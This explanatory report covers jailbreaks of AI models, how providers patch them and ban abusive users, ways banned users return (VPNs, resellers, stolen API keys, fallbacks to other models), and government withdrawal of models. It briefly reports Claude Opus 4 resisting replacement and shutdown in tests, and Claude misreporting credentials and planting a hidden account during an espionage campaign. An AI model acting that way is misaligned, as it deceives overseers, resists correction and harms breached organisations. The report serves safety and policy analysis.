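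The gain in security is less certain than it looks in the table. At the old design's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four serious breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and the prize rules between some of the rounds. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the first paper to 0.05% with the new design, but the drop is about a third when measured against the old design as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it.

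Paid attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the earlier two-stage system either. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme did find some for that earlier system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

OpenAI has been strengthening the main model as well as its filters. It reported that in its own tests with cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In Astra's system card, OpenAI notes that its fixed set of test attacks was designed to beat earlier models, which makes those models look worse. If the same is true of the cyber tests, the real improvement is smaller than the gap between the two figures. To check that Astra had learned to refuse more than the attacks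 in its training, OpenAI took half of the prompts in the fixed set from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. Astra still refused a high proportion of them.

### How long a break-in takes

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In its best-known comparison, of two systems released six months apart, testers got past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second system took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute credits extra layers of defence and the companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. Patching seems to directly explain part of the difference, since a developer that kept up with public jailbreaks would have closed the weakness that testers used against the first system.

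Developers have not made the same progress everywhere. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's attack team, reported jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not much harder to break. The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the work a company puts into them. This is good news for patching, which is one form of that work, but it also means an area the company neglects can stay weak through several generations of models.

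The results from 2026 are similar. The institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. With GPT-5.6, it found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security firm Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

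Those jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact, but some jailbreaks make a model less capable. When Anthropic tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, the model's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A patch can therefore help even when attackers find a way around it, if the new jailbreak makes the model less capable.

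FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, measures the same thing in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in July 2026 FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break, and costs across the four models differed by more than a hundredfold.

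FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol can be reconciled with the institute's. FAR.AI tested what an attacker could achieve with a given budget, and the institute's experts may have had help that an ordinary attacker would not. For an earlier test of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, versions of the model without some guardrails, and access to the monitoring models' reasoning. It also switched off some defences so that testers could attack the others separately. If the institute had similar help in its later tests, an outsider of equal skill would probably have needed more than six hours. A novice would need far longer, unless an expert published the method.

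### When discovery outruns repair

None of these measurements shows how much of the time attackers have a working jailbreak. That depends on how often people find new ones and how long each keeps working. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the two interact.

If people discover new universal jailbreaks for a model at an average rate of *r* per day, and each takes *d* days to patch, then an average of *r × d* jailbreaks are open at once. If the discoveries are independent of one another, at least one jailbreak is open for a fraction 1 − e^(−*rd*) of the time.

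| New jailbreaks per 30 days | Days each stays open | Average number open | Time with at least one open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 15 | 15 | 7.5 | Over 99% |
| 15 | 3 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 15 | 1 | 0.5 | 39% |

When discoveries are rare, faster patching makes a big difference. If people find one jailbreak a month, cutting the repair time from 15 days to 3 reduces the share of time with an open jailbreak from 39% to 10%. If they find one every other day, a 3-day repair time still leaves a jailbreak open 78% of the time, and the developer would have to patch each one within a day to bring that down to 39%.

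Suppose that each patch covers a class of attacks and so prevents four out of five later discoveries. New discoveries drop from fifteen a month to three, and with a repair time of 3 days, at least one jailbreak is open only 26% of the time. The developer could get the same result by patching single attacks five times as fast, in a little over 14 hours each, but that would leave little time to check for wrongly blocked requests.

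A jailbreak counts as open from the moment somebody discovers it, which may be long before the developer hears of it. Suppose that of the fifteen jailbreaks discovered each month, fourteen are reported promptly and stay open for 3 days, while one goes unreported and stays open for 90. At any given time, an average of 1.4 reported jailbreaks and 3 unreported ones would be open. In that case, the developer would gain more from better monitoring or a larger bounty than from faster retraining.

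The calculation leaves out two things that matter in practice. One published jailbreak often gives people ideas for others, so discoveries tend to come in bursts. Few attackers know about every open jailbreak, so the percentages are too high for a typical attacker.

Real models probably differ a great deal in how often people find new jailbreaks. One of the contributors to the AI Frontiers article had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly available methods. Faster patching won't help such a developer much until it has a better defence. Patching quickly is more worthwhile where a universal jailbreak costs more than $14,000 to find, because each patch makes an expensive discovery useless. Repair times are harder to estimate. For Claude Fable 5, the new classifier took at most 19 days, but the service was suspended for that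 whole period.

The value of a patch also depends on what the attacker wants. Peng and colleagues expected quick repairs to work best when an attacker needs many exchanges with the model, or when each harmful answer does only a little damage. A group that relies on a model for a months-long hacking campaign has to find a new jailbreak after every patch, but someone who needs only one dangerous answer can wait for the next jailbreak. If one new jailbreak appears each month, the average wait is a month at most, provided the attacker hears of it before the developer patches it.

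## Banning users

A developer that cannot prevent every jailbreak can still ban the people who use them. It can also ban people who misuse the model without a jailbreak. For example, a scammer might ask a chatbot to translate a love letter, then send it to two hundred people. The request is normal by itself, so the provider may notice the scam only if it looks at the account as a whole.

### From a flag to a ban

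In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicant proposed to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could help it spread and escape the immune system. Such work can lead to vaccines as well as weapons. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the staff who reviewed the request were worried because it involved both this subject and a military research institute. They opened an investigation even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

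The investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform sent its traffic through servers in the United States and used a zero-data-retention service, which keeps no record of what users write. Its developers also had their own accounts, which they got from resellers or registered to invented people. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay servers, and shared its findings with other AI companies and with governments. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

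Other investigations start with image matches, user reports or outside tips. Software can compare uploaded images with fingerprints of known child abuse material, and Anthropic (2026) attributes 12,614 of its 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026 to such matches. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists user reports as a second channel beside automated detection. A tip from a group of investigators called All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking user who was writing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

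Once staff find one bad account, they look for others that belong to the same people. The clues include shared servers, shared payment or contact details, and prompts built on the same template. Anthropic connected about 70 fake news sites to a single account because they all ran on one hosting set-up. The linked accounts can include ones that look harmless. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a group writing software for a Russian drone swarm, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work.

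The provider then passes on indicators, traces that others can search for, such as web domains, server addresses and the names of fake profiles. A social network can use these to remove profiles that an AI company can't remove itself. AI companies also share information with each other. OpenAI told Anthropic about people in Kenya who had come back to ChatGPT after a ban, and Anthropic then found a user producing political tweets in batches of 50.

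Users can harm many people before they are banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network in Cambodia whose members posed as lovers, investment experts, gambling sites and police officers. OpenAI investigated after a lead from WhatsApp and banned their accounts, but by then the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. The scammers' messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify this. Some of the people typing the messages may have been trafficking victims themselves, and the information OpenAI gave the authorities probably mattered more to them than the ban.

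### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, and they split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate.

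Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and started investigating immediately. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, so the last ones could have stayed active for as long as ten days after detection. That is quick for an investigation of this size, but the attack moved in hours. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and get in through it, and two to six hours to extract the data from a database and sort it.

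By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. It had taken login details, system settings and other sensitive data, and in at least one database Claude had created a hidden account for getting back in. Anthropic also saw signs that the group had handed its access to other teams. A ban could not undo any of this, and only the victims could close the hidden accounts and change the passwords. Warning them was therefore at least as important as banning the attackers.

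Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so readers cannot tell how long the group went unnoticed. It says that the cover story gave the operators enough time to start the campaign and that their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Simply counting suspicious techniques might not have singled them out. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, but found that it had used fewer hacking techniques (30) than several low-risk users.

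The group lost labour and had to find people to do most of the work or move to another model. Even that loss was smaller than it sounds, because Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check everything.

### Ways back in

The operator of the chikungunya platform was back on Claude within days of the ban. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the platform's customers still reached Claude through partners that retain no data. Claude also helped edit write-ups of the virus research. Anthropic's 30-day logs for models of Fable 5's class should make such activity harder to hide.

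Opening a new account is the simplest way for a banned user to return. One person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Someone with that many accounts loses almost no time when the provider closes one.

People who use a reseller don't have to sign up with the AI company themselves. Anthropic found that one account, registered to a randomly generated email address, served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it to draft a complete grant application for research on poxviruses in about an hour. Banning the account cut off all the customers at once, but they needed only another reseller to regain access. Some resellers also cheat their customers. One group sold cheap access to what it called Claude but secretly supplied a different model, and it stole its customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

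Banning is harder when an attacker uses stolen credentials, because the account belongs to an honest customer. In the spring of 2026 a hacker attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes a customer's software uses to identify itself. The hacker's requests were mixed in with the key owners' requests. A provider can cancel a stolen key, but that interrupts the owner's service, and the thief may have others.

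People can also switch to another company's model. The chikungunya platform's developers built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that resumed after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models.

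Users who run an open-weight model on their own machine have no account to ban. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) says that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models run locally. Yet the two Chinese groups in that report got round OpenAI's regional block to use ChatGPT. OpenAI could not tell why. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote more convincing English, or the groups' staff were just used to it. Either way, the choice suggests that losing ChatGPT was a disadvantage to them.

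### Identity checks and closed regions

A regional restriction bans whole countries in advance. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and OpenAI does not allow access from China. A VPN, which makes traffic appear to come from somewhere else, defeats a check based on location alone. Both Chinese groups in OpenAI's June report used VPNs, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that Russian users who promoted a dubious think tank did too. Iranian propagandists on Claude signed up with foreign phone numbers as well, but revealed themselves by naming their employers in conversation.

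Regional restrictions make enforcement easier, since evading them is itself grounds for a ban. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts of researchers working on venoms and toxins because they were in unsupported regions, so it did not have to determine whether they were designing painkillers or poisons.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced on a help page that it was introducing identity checks for a few uses, to prevent abuse, enforce its rules and meet legal obligations. The page is preserved in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). By September, Anthropic's systems could trigger a check when an account showed signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and the company banned accounts that failed.

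An identity check makes it harder to open a new account, because a convincing identity takes effort to fake, buy or borrow, while an email address costs almost nothing. But a reseller can pay somebody to pass the check, and someone with a stolen API key is using the account of a customer who may have already passed it. Criminals also beat identity checks in other industries, and AI companies should expect the same methods. One gang in Anthropic's report used automated tools to get through checks on exchanges and marketplaces, and tricked real people into completing checks that gave the gang a verified session.

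These restrictions fall hardest on people who don't try to evade them. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A chemist in Tehran who follows the rules has no access, but a propaganda office can use a VPN to get in until someone notices. Identity checks also exclude people without suitable documents, and may deter those with good reason to stay anonymous, such as a dissident who fears a data leak. Anthropic now wants to reserve the most advanced biology capabilities for vetted users, which would also exclude some legitimate researchers. Checks help in a crisis only if the company has already done them, as the nationality order of June 2026 showed.

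### What the totals count

Anthropic publishes its number of bans every six months. The table combines the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its Transparency Hub.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
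| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. The higher success rate could mean that the bans had become less accurate or that reviewers had become more willing to admit mistakes. Anthropic does not break the bans down by reason, so the totals do not distinguish a spammer's throwaway account from a spy's.

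If every review was correct, at least 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026 were wrongful. The total would be about 1.2 million if users who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did. It is probably well below that, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

A rising total does not show that bans are working, either, because better enforcement can raise or lower the published figure. In an invented example, one determined user keeps each account for 30 days before the provider finds it and needs 3 days to get another. That user has access 91% of the time and adds about 11 bans a year. If the provider finds each account in 3 days instead, access falls to 50% and the total rises to about 61 bans a year. If the provider still takes 30 days to find each account but uses identity checks to stretch the replacement time to 30 days, access also falls to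 50%, but the total drops to about 6 bans a year.

The threat reports are weak in a different way, because the companies pick the cases. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, and Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable, not as typical misuse. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to classify. The share that posed a medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second, though the researchers say better detection may explain part of the increase.

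These figures exclude undetected misuse and banned users who returned unnoticed. Both companies also have an interest in looking vigilant, so their admissions of failure are some of the most credible parts of the reports. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing how quickly the chikungunya platform came back.

### Who stays out

These reports do not follow banned users over time, so the effect of a ban has to be inferred from what each kind of user would need to do next. A ban probably stops most people who misuse a chatbot on impulse, have one account in their own name, and would not know where to find a reseller. It may also end a project that is still small. In June 2026 Anthropic banned a user who was building a commercial system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and found no evidence that anyone had yet used the system's later stages on real targets. The banned user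 could still rebuild it with another model.

Bans mostly just delay groups with money and technical staff. How much the delay hurts them depends on their deadline. A propaganda team that loses its accounts a week before an election may not recover before the vote, but the user in Kenya was working towards an election in 2027 and had months to start again.

A ban also matters less to a group that relies on people for its main work. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, described a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, produced much of its published material and could carry on without ChatGPT.

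Filters can still restrict users who return after a ban. The ban delayed the chikungunya platform's developers by a few days, and its operator easily got new accounts, but Claude's classifiers applied to those accounts too. The developers responded by routing biology questions to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a question Claude would normally reject reached Claude. The filter therefore kept them from using Claude for their most sensitive questions.

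Some users get what they need before the provider finds them. A consultant who probably worked for Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to write the software for a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the ban had no effect on the finished system, which runs in Mali on a local model.

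## Withdrawing a whole model

Besides banning individual users, a developer can withdraw a model from everyone. Companies do this routinely when they retire old models, normally with some notice and a newer model available to replace them. An emergency suspension uses the same controls, but it happens because someone with authority thinks the model is too dangerous to leave running, and users may get no notice.

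### OpenAI retires GPT-4o twice

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. So many paying customers objected that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only paying subscribers got the model back and that some users had grown attached to its people-pleasing manner. OpenAI (2026) later explained that these customers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

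On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, with 15 days' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that percentage counts everyone on ChatGPT, it understates the model's popularity, because people on the free plan had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August 2025. Even so, 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in the spring of 2025 would be half a million people.

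OpenAI also argued that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 offered a friendlier personality and more control over tone. It then retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Both retired models stayed available through the API, so people could still use GPT-4o through other companies' software.

OpenAI could evidently remove a model from ChatGPT for all users at once and restore it within a day, but it found it much harder to keep the model from paying customers. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for six more months, even though its flattery had forced the rollback of April 2025. OpenAI did not present either removal as a safety measure, and it might not have restored the model if it had. Still, users will protest most about losing a fault they enjoy, and a company that depends on subscriptions has a reason to listen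 to them.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

A company can bring back a retired model only if it still has the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

The promise covers storage but not access. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models, because even a little-used one needs servers with its weights loaded. Storing the weights as a file costs very little by comparison.

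Anthropic gave several reasons for the policy. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. More speculatively, the models themselves might have interests that matter morally. Anthropic also cited safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and, when left no other option, took what the company calls misaligned actions to avoid being shut down. Such resistance is a problem for anyone who relies on being able to withdraw a model. Anthropic hopes that handling retirement more gently will make it less alarming to models, but it reported no experiment testing whether the promise has this effect.

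Before retiring a model, Anthropic now interviews it and records any preferences it expresses, without promising to act on them. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole process. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026), Anthropic does not promise to keep other models available in the same way. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the company for going further than other AI labs but thought it still had to find a practical way to preserve access.

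The policy limits Anthropic's ability to correct its models, because it rules out destroying any model the company releases. Destruction is the most final option on O'Brien and colleagues' list of corrections. As worded, the promise makes no exception for a model withdrawn because it is dangerous. Someone could steal the stored weights, or a later management could put them back into service.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

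Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model for vetted cyberdefenders. Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the US government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

Three days later both models were offline. The times below come mainly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

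| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, June 11, evening | Amazon calls officials about a report showing how its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| Friday, June 12, early | Officials press Anthropic for hours to withdraw the model, by their account, and fail |
| 1 p.m. | The government phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down, by the company's account |
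| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control directive |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | The government allows Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

Anthropic therefore took less than five hours from the written order to withdraw a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI had taken about a day to roll back GPT-4o, but a rollback requires bringing an older version into service without an outage, while Anthropic only had to stop serving two models. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

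The order was narrower than the shutdown. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use the models and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Foreign nationals here are people who are neither US citizens nor lawful residents, so the order covered people living in the United States and many of Anthropic's staff.

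Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because Anthropic would have needed to know each user's immigration status, and many users have no account of their own. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that requests also arrive through customers' internal tools and automated agents. An American company's account might carry questions from an engineer in Toronto. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). This could permit a more selective response next time, though users would lose some privacy.

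### A cyber weapon or a routine bug hunt

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a more specific account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the jailbreak or pull the model. Fortune (2026) reported that senior officials called the export controls a last resort after hours of talks.

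A source familiar with Anthropic gave Fortune a different account, saying that before the demand there had been no sign that the government saw exports of Fable as a national security threat. The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the order, as well as about the danger.

On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a finding this narrow justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

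Anthropic later tested the comparison and reported in its June 30 redeployment post that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, every model tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi is made by a Chinese company, Moonshot, so a letter to Anthropic could not restrict it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. She thought the government's response was far out of line with the report.

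These tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers had not extracted anything rare, but weaker evidence about what a hostile expert could have extracted with the same jailbreak. Several models can find an easy flaw, but that is little evidence of whether the jailbreak would also have worked on a hard one, where Fable 5's extra ability would matter.

Anthropic's answer to this depends on how it sets its classifiers. It trains them to block clearly harmful and ambiguous requests, plus a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. This margin is larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets a user into the margin, or slightly into the ambiguous requests, while clearly harmful requests stay blocked. Anthropic says Amazon's technique was a minor jailbreak of this kind and exposed none of the hacking ability that sets the underlying model apart. Outsiders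 have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic set the boundaries itself.

The government has disclosed even less. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Anthropic says the Center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency, unless officials thought even a small gap in the safeguards was unacceptable for such a capable model.

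The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to find and repair vulnerabilities. The jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards was no obvious reason to withdraw Mythos 5, since the vetted defenders already had a version with fewer safeguards. The government's worry about foreign users did apply to Mythos 5, but a list of approved organisations could have dealt with much of it, as the government accepted two weeks later. An article from CEPA, a think tank, argues that the order was meant to stop cyberattacks but hurt defenders. Neither side has named an attack that the shutdown prevented, or one that succeeded because defenders had lost the model. The available evidence is consistent with a large safety gain, no gain, or a net loss.

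Part of the trouble was that the two sides had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack;
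- how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on effort, since it was close to a plain request. The scale would probably not have settled the argument in June, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about what the jailbreak made possible. But with the scale, they would at least have known which tests to run, and those tests take much less than two weeks.

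### The terms of the return

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed under the controls and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. This order makes some sense, because the government could check a short list of organisations by name, but for Fable 5 it had to rely on the filter.

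Fable 5 returned with the new classifier, which stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would work against other techniques.

The classifier's extra false alarms also made the model less useful to programmers. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had given access only to ordinary defensive work. If so, much of what the classifier stops is harmless even when it works perfectly. A company convinced that the jailbreak was trivial would be unlikely to have chosen this trade-off freely.

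The new classifier was only part of what Anthropic offered the government. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and set up a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock. It is therefore unclear how much the classifier, rather than these promises, changed officials' minds. Users regained access to a model withdrawn over a technical fault only after a negotiation.

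### Export law and hosted models

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter. US export law lets the department tell a single company, by private letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Kessler told Congress that the letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that Commerce had not sought an interagency review in this case.

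This was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict access to a particular AI model, and the law fits badly. The rule that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreigners. The larger difficulty is whether anybody exported anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the argument:

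1. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology to that person.
2. The Commerce Department has treated a release as something that reveals the technology itself, as handing over source code would, and has said that merely potential access is not enough.
3. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, and never sees the weights, the design or the code.
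4. Using the model is therefore probably not a release, and the department probably lacked the power to bar foreigners in the United States from using it.

The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, by training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. But distillation looks similar to working back from finished software to its source code, which a skilled engineer can do with a lot of effort, and the same export rules do not treat finished software as a release of technology.

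Rozenshtein suggests another legal basis, which is that export law also covers information needed to develop controlled items. That might include an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon. Stopping every answer to every foreigner would then be a precaution, and its justification would depend on how well Anthropic's filters work, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little reason to do so if existing law clearly covered such access.

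Export law fits weights best because a company can send a file of weights abroad, whereas a hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers. The government could switch off Fable 5 so quickly only because Anthropic had not sent the weights to anyone.

No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23 to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Members of Congress had already asked the department what facts the order was based on and whether the department had followed the required procedures, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

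The uncertainty made no difference on June 12. A company facing criminal penalties will usually comply before arguing, and Anthropic chose to negotiate. The threat also puts pressure on companies that have received no letter. In June the White House set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. HSF Kramer cites reports that OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request.

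One can approve of the intervention and still object to how the government made it. According to an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the episode was a disputed safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool, and Washington probably didn't mean to cut off Europe. Anthropic has taken a similar position, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts.

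### The European Commission's powers

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may also request that a provider meet its other duties under the Act or reduce a serious risk. The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the text as amended by the Digital Omnibus, which did not change this article. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply of a product, and a recall also covers items customers already have. The provider of a hosted model can do both by ending access.

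The Commission can back its request with a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion.

Article 93 sets loose conditions for withdrawing a model, requiring only that the withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate". Before the Commission can request measures to reduce an EU-wide risk, it must have evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated concern, but the article does not expressly attach this condition to a withdrawal. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes withdrawal as a measure for serious cases, and the Commission would have trouble defending it in less serious ones.

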